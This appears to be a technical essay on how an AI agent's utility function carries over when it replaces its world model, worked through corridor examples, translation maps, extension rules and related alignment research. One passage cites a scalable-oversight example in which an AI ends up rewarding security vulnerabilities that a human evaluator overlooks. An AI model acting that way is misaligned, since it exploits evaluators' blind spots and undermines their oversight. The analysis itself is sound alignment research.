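| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
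| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the old cells have 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the old cells have 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.495 | 2 | 3 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1, as he hoped, because the sensor terms require the new right end to correspond to old cell 4, the only old state where the sensor reads "right end". The same terms rule out his less favoured answer, in which the agent stands in the fourth of the five cells. The sensor reads "neither" there, so mapping that cell to old cell 4 with probability *p* gives a penalty of −ln(1 − *p*), which is infinite if *p* is 1.

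With these utilities, an agent that is unsure of the corridor's length can compare its actions. After the first "neither" in the earlier example, a step right has expected utility 9/22, or about 0.41, and a step left has 0. If the agent later reaches a right end without knowing which corridor it is in, it has no reason to walk back and find out, because both right ends are worth 1.

The maps are much worse at prediction than this suggests. When the agent steps right from the middle of the long corridor, it moves to cell 4, but the imitation gives cell 4 a probability of 0.36 and the right end 0.50. De Blanc observed that translating a state there and back nearly recovers the original, but this is true mainly of the ends. The middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.28. The total divergence of his printed maps over all the columns is about 6.9, where a perfect imitation would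 score 0. The goal is still preserved because it depends only on the right end, which translates almost perfectly.

### No new state can beat the best old one

Because every translated utility is an average of old ones, it has to lie between the lowest and the highest:

min U ≤ U′(*s′*) ≤ max U.

This has some advantages. The new utilities are automatically on the old scale, so one model's large numbers can't dominate the others. If the programmer multiplies all the old utilities by 10 or adds 3 to them, the translated ones change in the same way. An improbable model also has limited influence. If the old utilities run from 0 to 1 and a new model has probability 0.01, changing its translation map changes the expected utility of an action by at most 0.01.

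But the bound also prevents the agent from recognising that something is better or worse than anything in its old model. Suppose the new model includes a cell that is on fire. The worst old cells have utility 0, so the burning cell's utility must be at least 0, and the agent would rather risk the fire than accept a slightly lower chance of reaching the right end. Likewise, a sailor whose old model contained only India and drowning could never prefer America to India, even after discovering it.

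Repeated translation can also shrink the range of utilities. Suppose an agent replaces its model ten times, and each time the best new state corresponds to the best old one with probability 0.9 and to a state with utility 0 otherwise. A goal that started with a utility of 1 ends with about 0.35. The agent can avoid this loss by keeping the original model and translating from it directly each time, as in de Blanc's plan for an agent with many models.

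### Ten positions become a hundred

Thomas Colthurst raised another objection in 2013. Suppose an agent thinks the world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. It then discovers that the line has positions 0 to 99. The obvious map sends each new position *x* to the old position *x*/10, rounded down. Positions 0 to 9 therefore all have utility 0, positions 10 to 19 have utility 1, and so on. An agent at position 90 has no reason to continue to 99, although its old goal was to get as far along the line as possible. Colthurst wanted a smooth function such as *x*/10, and proposed choosing one with a prior over utility functions.

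A commenter replied that de Blanc's map is stochastic, so the utilities needn't jump. This is right, but the function Colthurst suggested still can't result, because it gives 9.9 at position 99 and no average of the old utilities can exceed 9. The agent could use *x*/11 instead. Position 50, for example, would correspond to old position 4 with probability 0.45 and old position 5 with probability 0.55, which gives about 4.5.

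A smooth map exists, but the minimisation may not find it. In the corridor, the utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 became 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, with larger gaps at the ends than in the middle. Even spacing would give the second cell 0.75, which requires mapping it to the old left end with probability at least 1/4, and the sensor terms penalise that. The transition terms also cause difficulty for Colthurst's line, because one step in the old model covers about as much of the line as ten or eleven steps in the new one. De Blanc listed differently sized time steps among the problems he left open.

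### Mirror images and bad searches

Suppose the corridor's two ends look alike, so that the sensor reads only "end" or "not an end". The agent can still tell them apart because both models share the actions "left" and "right". In the long corridor, a step right from cell 4 leads to the right end. Under the mirror-image map, which sends the new right end to the old left end, the agent would have to imitate this with a step right that leads to the old left end. That never happens in the old model, so the divergence is infinite.

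The confusion becomes possible if the actions are symmetrical too. Suppose the agent can only "stay" or "wander", and wandering moves it one cell in a random direction. The mirror-image map then scores exactly as well as the correct one. Even if the "new" model is an exact copy of the old one, both maps achieve a perfect score of 0 and meet all of de Blanc's requirements, but an agent at the right end would stay there under one map and wander off under the other. A designer could break the tie by also requiring the map to match the agent's beliefs about where it is now.

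Hill-climbing may also fail to find the overall minimum. De Blanc's program found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small change improves, and he kept the best of ten runs. A poor translation is harder to notice than a poor prediction, because the agent can't tell from its sensor readings that it is pursuing the wrong utilities.

The same difficulty arises with text embeddings, on a much larger scale. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and different models produce incompatible lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained maps in both directions between pairs of models without matching any text's embedding in one model with its embedding in the other. As in de Blanc's method, the only guidance comes from structure. A round trip should return an embedding to roughly where it started, translated embeddings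 should be hard to tell from real ones, and translation should preserve the similarities between texts. The training is unstable, so they too kept the best of several runs.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) does this with less computation. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters across the two models so that the similarities among one model's clusters follow the same pattern as those among the other's. It then fits a linear map and refines it. The matching depends on its starting point, so Dar repeats it and combines the results.

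*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies this method to brain responses to images. The maps between people again depend on the starting point, so the paper generates several candidate maps for each pair of people and keeps those that agree when checked through a third person. For example, mapping from Ann to Bob and then to Carol should give about the same result as mapping directly from Ann to Carol.

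An agent with models of four, five and six cells could run the same check, which should help it reject poor local optima. But the check wouldn't solve the mirror problem, because two reversals cancel out. Each of the three maps may be correct or reversed, which gives eight combinations. Four of these pass the check, and the map from five cells to four is reversed in two of those four.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes matching individual items from matching only their overall distribution. Suppose the new model is an exact copy of the four-cell corridor, and the agent is equally likely to be in any cell. The mirror-image map reproduces the distribution over cells perfectly but maps every cell to the wrong one.

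A translation can fit well on average and still get particular items wrong. For one pair of embedding models, Jha and colleagues found that the closest match to a translated embedding was the right text 84% of the time on the kind of text used in training, but only 1% of the time on medical records. The average similarity between the translated embedding and the correct one was almost the same in both cases, at 0.83 and 0.82. An agent with a goal about one particular patient would need the right record, and it could not tell from the average similarity whether it had the right one.

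### What the fit leaves out

A commenter in the early forum discussion of the paper complained that de Blanc hadn't explained why he chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the true distribution and the approximation. There is at least a practical reason for the direction he chose. With the two swapped, the divergence would be infinite whenever the approximation gave any probability to something that never happens. Four cells can't reproduce the behaviour of five exactly, so every pair of maps would then have an infinite score.

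Adding up the columns with equal weight is harder to justify, because a cell that the agent will never visit counts as much as its goal. If the designer added a second button that also moved the agent right, the transition terms for "right" would count twice, which could change the best map and therefore the utilities. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was too slow for large models.

A more serious problem is that the fit uses only what the old model could represent. Suppose the agent that mistook the closet for the right end has now learned the correct model, in which the closet is a separate state. The sensor still reads "right end" in the closet, so the sensor terms favour mapping the closet to old cell 4, which gives it a utility near 1. The agent would then count being in the closet as success, even though it knew it was there.

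The same happens with any difference that the old model ignored. Suppose the new model also records whether someone is asleep on the floor of the last cell, where the agent would run them over. If the map sends the last cell to old cell 4 whether or not someone is there, both states have utility 1. The programmer would presumably have scored them differently, but could not in a model without people.

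The method also ignores how the agent came to change its model. If builders knocked through the right-hand wall to add the fifth cell, the spot that used to be the right end is now the fourth cell. A programmer who wanted the agent at that spot, perhaps to guard a door, would want it to stay there. Colthurst suggested treating the map as given instead of computing it from structure, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. This seems right for the builders case, but an agent that walks further than expected may learn the new length without learning where the extra cell is.

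### Describing the goal and looking for it

A designer could instead describe the goal and let the agent look for whatever fits the description in each new model. Hibbard (2012) proposes such an agent in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In one of his examples, the utility function equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a model of the world and then searches it for a structure that matches "John Smith" and another that matches his health. The description could include text, pictures or recordings.

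The agent first picks the model *q* that maximises

P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|),

where *h* is its history of actions and observations and |*q*| is the length of the model's program. It then averages utility over the hidden states that this model allows. So Hibbard's agent keeps its state uncertainty but drops its model uncertainty, by acting as if the most probable model were certainly correct.

That can lead to bad decisions. After the first "neither" in the earlier example, the long corridor has probability 6/11. Suppose a lever is worth 1 in the long corridor and −10 in the short one. The lever's expected utility over both models is −4, but an agent that considers only the more probable model assigns it a utility of 1 and pulls it. If another reading then made the short corridor slightly more probable than the long one, the agent would switch to the short corridor's utilities all at once.

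Hibbard gives a small worked example with three hidden on-off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent's utility is 1 when its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. After a training period, the agent very probably learns the correct model and finds that exactly one variable fits the description, which it has to infer from the other two. It could also tamper with its own observations, but it doesn't, because this would make its inferences worse and lower its expected utility.

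The description fails if no variable fits it, or if several do. Hibbard accepts this and says the agent may then fail or keep learning in the hope of finding a match. A match can also change as the agent's model improves. He thinks the approach is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but workable in the physical world, where designers can safely assume that any good model will contain things like people and buildings.

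In the corridor, the wording of a description determines which cell it refers to in the new model, whereas de Blanc relied on the models' structure to match them. "The cell where the sensor reads *right end*" now refers to the fifth cell, and "the fourth cell from the left" refers to the fourth. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so the programmer might not have noticed that they differed.

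Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering". A concept splinters when a better model separates features that used to go together and no single natural version of the concept remains. In the four-cell corridor, the goal is the fourth cell, which is also furthest to the right and the only place that reads "right end". Once there is a fifth cell, the fourth is no longer furthest to the right and no longer reads "right end". The closet separates the reading from the position. More detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the agent discovers that its corridor is painted two shades of blue, the goal is as clear as before. Armstrong suggests that an agent should become more cautious, or ask a person, when its goal splinters, whereas de Blanc's map assigns a utility to every new state without indicating that the goal has splintered.

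In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) replaces the map with a relation, which lists the pairs of old and new states that could describe the same situation. The relation might pair the middle cell of the long corridor with both old cell 2 and old cell 3, but it doesn't measure how closely the middle cell resembles each. If those old cells have utilities 1 and 2, a weighted average could give the middle cell any utility from 1 to 2.

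He then measures the severity of an ontological crisis by how far the two models' probabilities must change for both to come from a single distribution over the related pairs. Suppose each model spreads its probability evenly over its cells, and the relation pairs the two left ends, the two right ends, old cell 2 with new cells 2 and 3, and old cell 3 with new cells 3 and 4. Each end has probability 1/4 in the old model and 1/5 in the new one. The total change needed is 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 2.

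The measure takes the relation as given. If the relation paired every old cell with every new one, the severity would be 0, but the agent would have no idea where its goal was. The measure reflects how much the predictions differ and how probable the situations are in which they differ. Armstrong notes that it does not depend on whether the new model is a completely different way of seeing the world.

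### Which concepts carry over

How well any of this works depends on how much the two models have in common. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that the usual measures exaggerate this convergence, because larger networks score as more similar even without real agreement. After correcting for size, they found that most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

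You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they built the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links. When they also required the links to match in length, the agreement weakened, and the stricter the requirement, the less the agreement grew with capability. This is a reason for caution if an agent's utility depends on such distances. "Something like this example" may translate well, but a trade-off that depends on exactly how similar two things are may not.

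Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They consider two observations and a hidden variable that satisfies two conditions:

- Once you know the variable, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- Either observation is enough, by itself, to reveal the variable.

They call such a variable a natural latent. Suppose another model makes the same predictions about the two observations and has its own hidden variable that explains everything connecting them. Each observation alone reveals the natural latent, so the latent is part of what connects them, and the other model's variable must determine it. The second condition is also necessary, because the other model could use either observation itself as its hidden variable. A concept is therefore guaranteed a counterpart only if it is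 recoverable from each observation alone.

Temperature is one of their examples. Measuring one part of a gas in equilibrium gives a very good estimate of the temperature everywhere, and once you know the temperature, the details of one part are almost no help in predicting the details of a distant part. The theorem tolerates small errors of this kind, so it offers some hope for de Blanc's agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. A quantum model that explains why distant parts of the gas behave alike should contain something equivalent to temperature, even if it contains no clearly defined atoms.

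Suppose the agent in the corridor has a camera and a bumper, and each detects whether the agent is at the left end, the right end or neither. The concept "at the right end" then carries over to the five-cell model, because either device can detect it. "In cell 3" doesn't carry over, because neither device can distinguish cell 3 from cell 2. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since the two corridor models assign different probabilities to the right end, but its conclusion holds here because the camera and the bumper still agree in the longer corridor.

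An agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted badly, so the assumption of equal predictions is a limitation. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that natural latents don't always exist, and that agents would still have to work out which concepts in the two models match.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to translate between an AI's concepts and those of a person who evaluates its behaviour. They assume that the value the person gives an outcome is the sum of the strengths of its features, each multiplied by that feature's value. If a linear map turns the AI's features into the person's, both for what really happens and for what the person believes happened, the AI can express the person's values in terms of its own features. Feature strengths aren't probabilities, so the bound on de Blanc's translated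 utilities doesn't apply, and an outcome with three times as much of a good feature can be worth three times as much.

An AI may be able to express a person's values without knowing what they are. In one of their examples, a person scores pieces of code whose relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability that the person doesn't notice. The person thinks none of the code has a vulnerability, so they would give the same scores whether vulnerabilities were worth −10 or 10 to them, and the AI could end up rewarding vulnerabilities. If the person also scores a valid piece of code with a vulnerability they do notice, the AI can subtract the value of validity to find out what the vulnerability is worth to them.

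## Dropping the split: one model with utilities on some states

To eliminate the distinction, de Blanc suggests starting from a single model in which the programmer has given utilities to only some states. The merged corridor is such a model, with utilities for four of its nine states. Translation derives the other five utilities by comparing two models. De Blanc suggests that the agent instead generalise from the four it already has.

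### What a partial utility function leaves open

Let *S* be the set of the model's states, and *D* the set of states that have utilities. A partial utility function U gives a number to each state in *D*. An extension of U is a utility function V on all of *S* that agrees with U on *D*. In the corridor, every choice of five numbers for the long cells gives an extension, and U gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

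Wei Dai thinks people are in a similar position. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai calls this the "partial utility function problem". Even within the rough model of the world that people use every day, their utility function seems to return "I don't know" for some states. Dai's example is a world with an unimaginably large number of people.

An action's expected utility is a sum over all its possible outcomes, so an agent can't calculate it if even one of them has no utility. An agent that never rules out any outcome completely would have this problem with every action.

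*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) describes a human case that the philosopher L. A. Paul has discussed. You have never eaten Vegemite and must decide whether to try it. Standard decision theory needs your utility for eating it, which you can't access because you don't know what eating it is like. You could find out by taking a bite, but De Blanc's agent can't learn what the fifth cell is worth by standing in it, however long it stays, because its sensor reports only where the ends are.

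### Acting with the gaps left in

Perhaps the agent can manage without extending its utility function. Suppose it can choose between a sure outcome with utility 0.5 and pressing a button. The button has a 1% chance of leading to an outcome with utility 1, and a 99% chance of leading to a state with no assigned utility.

The crudest rule is to score every undefined state as zero. The button is then worth 0.01, and the agent sensibly takes the sure outcome. But the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. If the programmer subtracts 1 from every utility in *D*, the agent's preferences among those states stay the same, but the sure outcome is now worth −0.5 and the button 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so the agent presses it.

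A designer can adopt this rule without noticing. The probabilities in AIXI's mixture can add up to less than 1, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that AIXI's usual value formula makes death equivalent to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even if the designer never specified that reward. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and some alternative has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, adding the same constant to every reward wouldn't change what the agent does.

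Another rule ignores the undefined states and rescales the remaining probabilities:

EU(*a* | *D*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) U(*s*) / Σ P(*s* | *a*), with both sums over the states in *D*.

This rule doesn't depend on the zero point, but it can favour reckless gambles. The button is worth 0.01/0.01 = 1, so it beats the sure 0.5, and would still beat it if the chance of the good outcome were one in a million. Ignoring the undefined states amounts to giving them the average utility of the action's other possible outcomes. The same undefined state is then worth 1 if the agent reaches it with this button and 0.2 if it reaches it with a button whose other outcomes average 0.2, and no single extension of the utility function could give it both values.

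The most careful rule is to prefer one action to another only if every extension agrees. For actions *a* and *b*, the difference in expected utility under an extension V is

Σ over *D* of [P(*s* | *a*) − P(*s* | *b*)] U(*s*) + Σ outside *D* of [P(*s* | *a*) − P(*s* | *b*)] V(*s*).

If any bracket in the second sum is not zero, a large enough positive or negative V(*s*) can reverse the ranking. So the extensions can agree on a preference only when both actions give the same probability to every undefined state. After the first "neither" in the corridor, a step right leads to long 3, 4 or 5 and a step left leads to long 1, 2 or 3, so the agent can't rank the two steps.

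Limiting the extensions helps a little. If every utility must lie between 0 and 1, the expected utility of a step right minus that of a step left can be anywhere from −3/22 to 13/22, so the two are still unranked. But if the agent had given the short corridor a probability above 4/7, instead of 5/11, a step right would have been better under every permitted extension. The rule can therefore rank the two steps when the gaps are improbable enough, but someone has to justify the limits.

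### Histories that some hypotheses leave unfinished

AIXI's mixture has gaps of this kind when its utility function assigns values to whole histories, because some programs in the mixture leave their histories unfinished. In Wyeth and Hutter's two-action example, action 2 earns more at each step but may leave the history unfinished. Treating an unfinished history as death makes action 1 the better choice.

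Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose interpreting it as ignorance instead, so that any continuation is possible. They then value a policy by assuming that the missing probability is distributed over the continuations in the worst way for that policy.

The only rewards in the example are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. That adds a further 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2. Another option, Solomonoff normalisation, rescales the remaining probabilities, as does the rule that ignores undefined states.

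| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling what remains | 1 | 2 |

The agent makes the same predictions in the first two rows but chooses differently. The worst case also depends on which rewards the designer has listed as possible. If 0 were on the list, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the value of always taking action 2 would fall back to 2/3.

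The worst-case rule behind the second row also involves choosing an extension. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for utilities that are never negative, the rule gives the same value as ordinary expected utility when each unfinished history has the utility of its worst continuation. This choice is pessimistic, and they say that ignorance doesn't justify pessimism. They suggest that a better-founded way of rescaling might exist.

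Experience won't settle the matter either, because an agent never observes what its own unfinished history was worth. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. Each time it survives, the hypotheses that predicted death lose weight. AIXI can still expect death from actions it hasn't tried.

### Filling gaps by smoothness

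If the agent needs an extension anyway, the natural idea is that similar states should have similar utilities. To make this precise, choose a distance *d* between states and a maximum slope *L*, and require that

|V(*s*) − V(*t*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*s*, *t*) for every pair of states.

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. As long as the given utilities satisfy the condition themselves, a classical theorem of McShane and Whitney supplies the highest and lowest extensions that do so:

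highest V(*x*) = the minimum over *s* in *D* of U(*s*) + *L* × *d*(*s*, *x*)

lowest V(*x*) = the maximum over *s* in *D* of U(*s*) − *L* × *d*(*s*, *x*).

Every other extension that satisfies the condition lies between them. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the two to measure how strongly the known values constrain an unknown one.

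Suppose the states are positions on a long line, with utility 0 at position 0 and utility 1 at position 4, and smoothness limits the slope to at most 0.25. Between the two known positions, the highest and lowest extensions agree, so the gap is zero. At position 2, for example, both give 0.5. Beyond the known positions the extensions diverge, and at position 10 the highest gives 2.5 and the lowest gives −0.5.

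That is a serious weakness for an agent that finds the world is larger than it expected. Under the highest extension, utility keeps rising past position 4, so the agent should keep walking for ever. Under the lowest, utility falls past position 4, so the agent should go back there. The midpoint of the two is 1 at every position from 4 onwards, so the agent has no reason to move. All three extensions have a slope of at most 0.25 and are consistent with everything the programmer wrote.

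The modeller also has to choose the distance, and the extended rewards depend on that choice. *Dreaming machine learning* (2019) applies McShane's formula to reinforcement learning on financial markets, extending a reward defined on some market states to all of them. Its distance accounts for the trend that a state represents as well as the size of the numbers, which is a judgement about what matters in a market.

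Smoothness has a different use when utilities apply to infinite histories. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the first step at which it takes action 1. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting for ever gives no reward, so there is no best policy. They rule out such cases by requiring continuity, which roughly means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Some extensions would break this condition, and the agent might then have no best policy.

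### Symmetry and simplicity

Colthurst, who objected that de Blanc's map would turn a smooth utility function into a step function, suggested that a designer should give the agent a prior over utility functions. He called the preferences behind such a prior "meta-preferences" and listed smoothness, symmetry and simplicity as examples. A programmer can't leave these out, because if a robot is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another, its original utilities don't make it cautious about the new one.

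Symmetry means that if you can swap some states without changing what any action does, a utility function that the swap also leaves unchanged should be strongly preferred. If the merged model contained two identical four-cell corridors, they could be swapped in this way, and the right end of the second would get the same utility as the right end of the first. But a four-cell corridor and a five-cell corridor can't be swapped this way, so symmetry doesn't apply in de Blanc's example.

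Symmetry can also conflict with the goal. In the corridor with identical ends and random wandering, left and right are symmetrical, but the programmer may want the agent at the right-hand end. So symmetry can only be a preference that the given utilities may override.

Simplicity means preferring utility functions that a short, fast program can compute. The following rules all give the short corridor's cells the utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1.

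| The utility is 1 if ... | Long cells with utility 1 |
|---|---|
| the sensor reads "right end" | 5 |
| the cell number is 4 | 4 |
| the cell number is 4 or more | 4 and 5 |
| the state is the fourth of the nine | none |

Which rule is shortest depends on how the designer stored the states. If the merged model numbers the states 1 to 9, starting with the short corridor, the last rule may be the shortest, and it makes the whole long corridor worthless. Colthurst noted that measuring simplicity requires writing states as strings of digits, and did not think this was a real restriction for a robot. But relabelling the states could then change the agent's goal, which de Blanc's first requirement for a translation map was meant to prevent.

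### Two blocks that never meet

In Colthurst's version of smoothness, two states are nearby if one or more actions move a lot of probability from one to the other. This fits de Blanc's proposal well because the model already includes the transition matrices, so it needs no extra measure of distance.

Within a connected model it gives reasonable answers. Suppose the agent has only the five-cell model, and the programmer has given utility 0 to the left end and 1 to the right end. To find the smoothest extension, minimise

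Σ *w*(*s*, *t*) × (V(*s*) − V(*t*))²,

where the sum covers all pairs of states, and *w*(*s*, *t*) is 1 for neighbouring cells and 0 for all other pairs. The result is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. (It changes the goal slightly, since the agent now gets some credit for coming close.)

The merged corridor is different because no action leads from one block to the other. Every *w* that links the blocks is therefore 0, and the sum splits into two parts:

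(a sum over the short cells) + (a sum over the long cells).

The programmer's utilities fix the short part. They don't appear in the long part, which reaches its minimum of 0 when all five long cells have the same utility. That utility can be any number, such as 0, 1 or −40.

Limiting the slope of the utility function doesn't help either. If distance is the number of steps between two states, cells in the short corridor are infinitely far from cells in the long one. The utilities on the short corridor therefore place no bounds on those on the long corridor, which can follow any function with a permitted slope. A prior over utility functions has the same problem if it treats the blocks as independent.

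Smoothness along transitions therefore carries no information from the old model to the new one. If the programmer had wanted the agent at the left end of the short corridor instead of the right, the set of smoothest extensions to the long corridor would be the same.

Suppose all the long cells have utility *c*. After the first "neither", a step right is worth 5/22 + 6*c*/11 and a step left is worth 6*c*/11. The agent steps right, but only because it might be in the short corridor. The value of *c* doesn't matter, since no action changes the agent's chance of being in a long cell. If the agent knows that it started at the left end and reads "right end" for the first time after four steps, it is certain that it is in long 5 but has no reason to stay there.

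Armstrong's *AI ontology crises* (2011) considers an agent that can no longer influence its own utility, and suggests it would most likely become catatonic. A commenter replied that it would more probably act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which its utility was easier to influence. The commenter's prediction fits this agent, which chooses every action as though the corridor were certain to be short, even if the probability of that is only 0.001.

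Adding transitions between the blocks would connect them. For example, builders might sometimes add a cell at the right-hand end, which moves the agent from each short cell to the long cell with the same number. If these new links have a weight of 0.01, against 1 for links between neighbouring cells, the smoothest extension now gives the long cells utilities of about 0.244, 0.246, 0.251, 0.259 and 0.259.

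The goal has carried over, but in a strange form. The fourth and fifth cells have equal utilities, because the fifth is linked only to the fourth. Utilities vary by only about 0.015 across the whole corridor, so the agent would hardly care where it stood, and with a smaller weight on the builders' links it would care even less. How much an agent wants to reach the end of a corridor shouldn't depend on how often builders visit. De Blanc's example also has no builders, because the corridor had five cells all along.

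### Similarity from readings or from structure

If transitions can't connect the two blocks, we need another way to decide which long cells resemble which short ones. Sensor readings are one candidate, because both blocks share them. If we treat two states as close when they produce the same reading, long 5 gets utility 1 from short 4, long 1 gets 0 from short 1, and the middle cells get 0 from short 2 and short 3, as de Blanc wanted.

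The extension works because the original goal happens to depend only on the reading. States with the same reading are at distance 0, so any slope limit forces their utilities to be equal. If the programmer had given the short cells utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, short 2 and short 3 would have the same reading but different utilities, so no extension would satisfy the limit. With the original utilities, the closet that reads "right end" gets utility 1, as it does under de Blanc's map.

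A finer comparison uses the structure of each block, by looking at the readings that would follow each action.

| Long cell | Reading now | After a step left | After a step right | Short cells with the closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | left end | neither | 1 |
| 2 | neither | left end | neither | 2 |
| 3 | neither | neither | neither | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | neither | neither | right end | 3 |
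| 5 | right end | neither | right end | 4 |

Four of the long cells match a short cell exactly on these readings. The fifth, long 3, differs by one reading from both short 2 and short 3. If the agent fills in each missing utility from the closest short cells, and splits ties evenly, the long corridor's cells get utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

The last column also nearly matches the map that de Blanc's program found, which split the middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. They are similar because any rule that fills the gaps with weighted averages of the given utilities amounts to a translation map like de Blanc's, with the weights as its entries. The agent now has one model instead of two, but it still has to work out which state of one block corresponds to which state of the other, and it faces the same difficulties with mirror images, closets and differences that the old model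 left out.

The merged model also retains the old ones. Anyone can recover them from the transition matrices by checking which states the agent can travel between. The programmer loses only the note on which block had the utilities and why, and the list of states in *D* records most of that.

De Blanc's proposal is more promising when the states without utilities belong to the same block as the states with them. For example, a programmer who has assigned utilities to a thousand arrangements of furniture in a room might reasonably expect an agent to estimate the rest by assuming that similar arrangements have similar utilities. But this agent is uncertain only about the state of a model it already accepts, so it does not have the problem that led de Blanc to propose dropping the distinction between model and state uncertainty.

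### A prior held in place by a map

Colthurst's own proposal uses a condition as well as smoothness. It takes a map from new states to old ones as given, and requires the average utility of all the new states that map to an old state to equal that old state's utility. The agent then picks the utility function with the highest prior among those that meet this condition.

In the corridor, suppose the map pairs both long 2 and long 3 with short 2, and pairs long 1, 4 and 5 with short 1, 3 and 4 respectively. The condition makes long 5 worth 1 and long 1 and 4 worth 0. It also requires long 2 and long 3 to average 0, so they could be worth 5 and −5. A preference for smoothness makes both worth 0, because the map has already fixed some of the utilities in the long block.

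Colthurst's line turns out to have a hundred positions instead of ten, and the function he wanted, *x*/10, doesn't quite meet the condition. New positions 30 to 39 correspond to old position 3, which had utility 3. Under *x*/10, their utilities run from 3.0 to 3.9 and average 3.45, which is 0.45 too high. Every other group of ten is too high by the same amount, so *x*/10 − 0.45 meets the condition exactly. Subtracting the constant doesn't affect any choice the agent makes, even if the agent still thinks the line might have only ten positions, because nothing it does can change how many there are.

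The staircase that Colthurst wanted to avoid also meets the condition exactly, because all ten positions in a group have the old utility. Only the prior favours the slope over the staircase.

The corrected function runs from −0.45 at position 0 to 9.45 at position 99, while the old utilities ran from 0 to 9. So this method can give a new state a higher utility than every old state, which a weighted average of old utilities cannot do.

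### Utilities without a ceiling

Letting utilities go beyond the old range can make expected utility infinite or undefined when the agent considers infinitely many models. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) studied an agent whose prior gives every computable environment some probability, and whose utility depends on the infinite sequence of things it perceives. Suppose a program can find, for any target, a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If a program can also find, for any target, a finite string that guarantees at most that much utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

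In De Blanc's proof, the environments' probabilities shrink at a computable rate. Let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs before it stops. B outgrows every computable function infinitely often, so it repeatedly outgrows the rate at which the probabilities shrink. De Blanc uses these outputs to build environments with huge utilities. Infinitely many of them have a utility larger than 1 divided by their probability, so each adds at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum does not converge.

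To see how this affects an extension, suppose the agent's sensor displays the number of its cell, and its utility is one tenth of the highest number it ever reads. A 100-bit program might describe a corridor in which the agent starts at cell 10¹⁰⁰. That program has a weight of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹ but adds about 8 × 10⁶⁸ to the expected utility of every policy, including standing still. Slightly longer programs describe far longer corridors. The same slope of 0.1 would do no harm on a line with a hundred positions.

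De Blanc listed four ways to avoid the problem. The designer could use a utility function that doesn't depend on perceptions, one that no program can compute, a smaller set of environments, or a bounded utility function, which De Blanc thought might be simplest. The corridor agent uses the first option, since its utility depends on its hidden cell, but this doesn't guarantee that it avoids the problem. De Blanc noted that the result would then depend on the particular utility function, and that his argument might extend to a wider class.

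His translation maps keep utilities within the old range, so they stay bounded automatically. A designer who generalises within a single model has to add a bound explicitly. A bound wider than the old range lets the agent prefer some new states to its old goal, but the designer then has to decide how much better than the old goal a state could be.

### An agent that never changes its model

Another way to avoid generalising is to give the agent a complete utility function at the start and never let it replace its model. According to the commenter who disagreed with Armstrong about the catatonic agent, an agent with a prior and a utility function over the same set of states can never abandon that set. If the prior is rich enough, the agent explains any new observations using the states it already has. Otherwise it becomes more and more confused. In both cases the utility function still applies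 unchanged, but it may no longer correspond to reality in the way the agent's designers intended.

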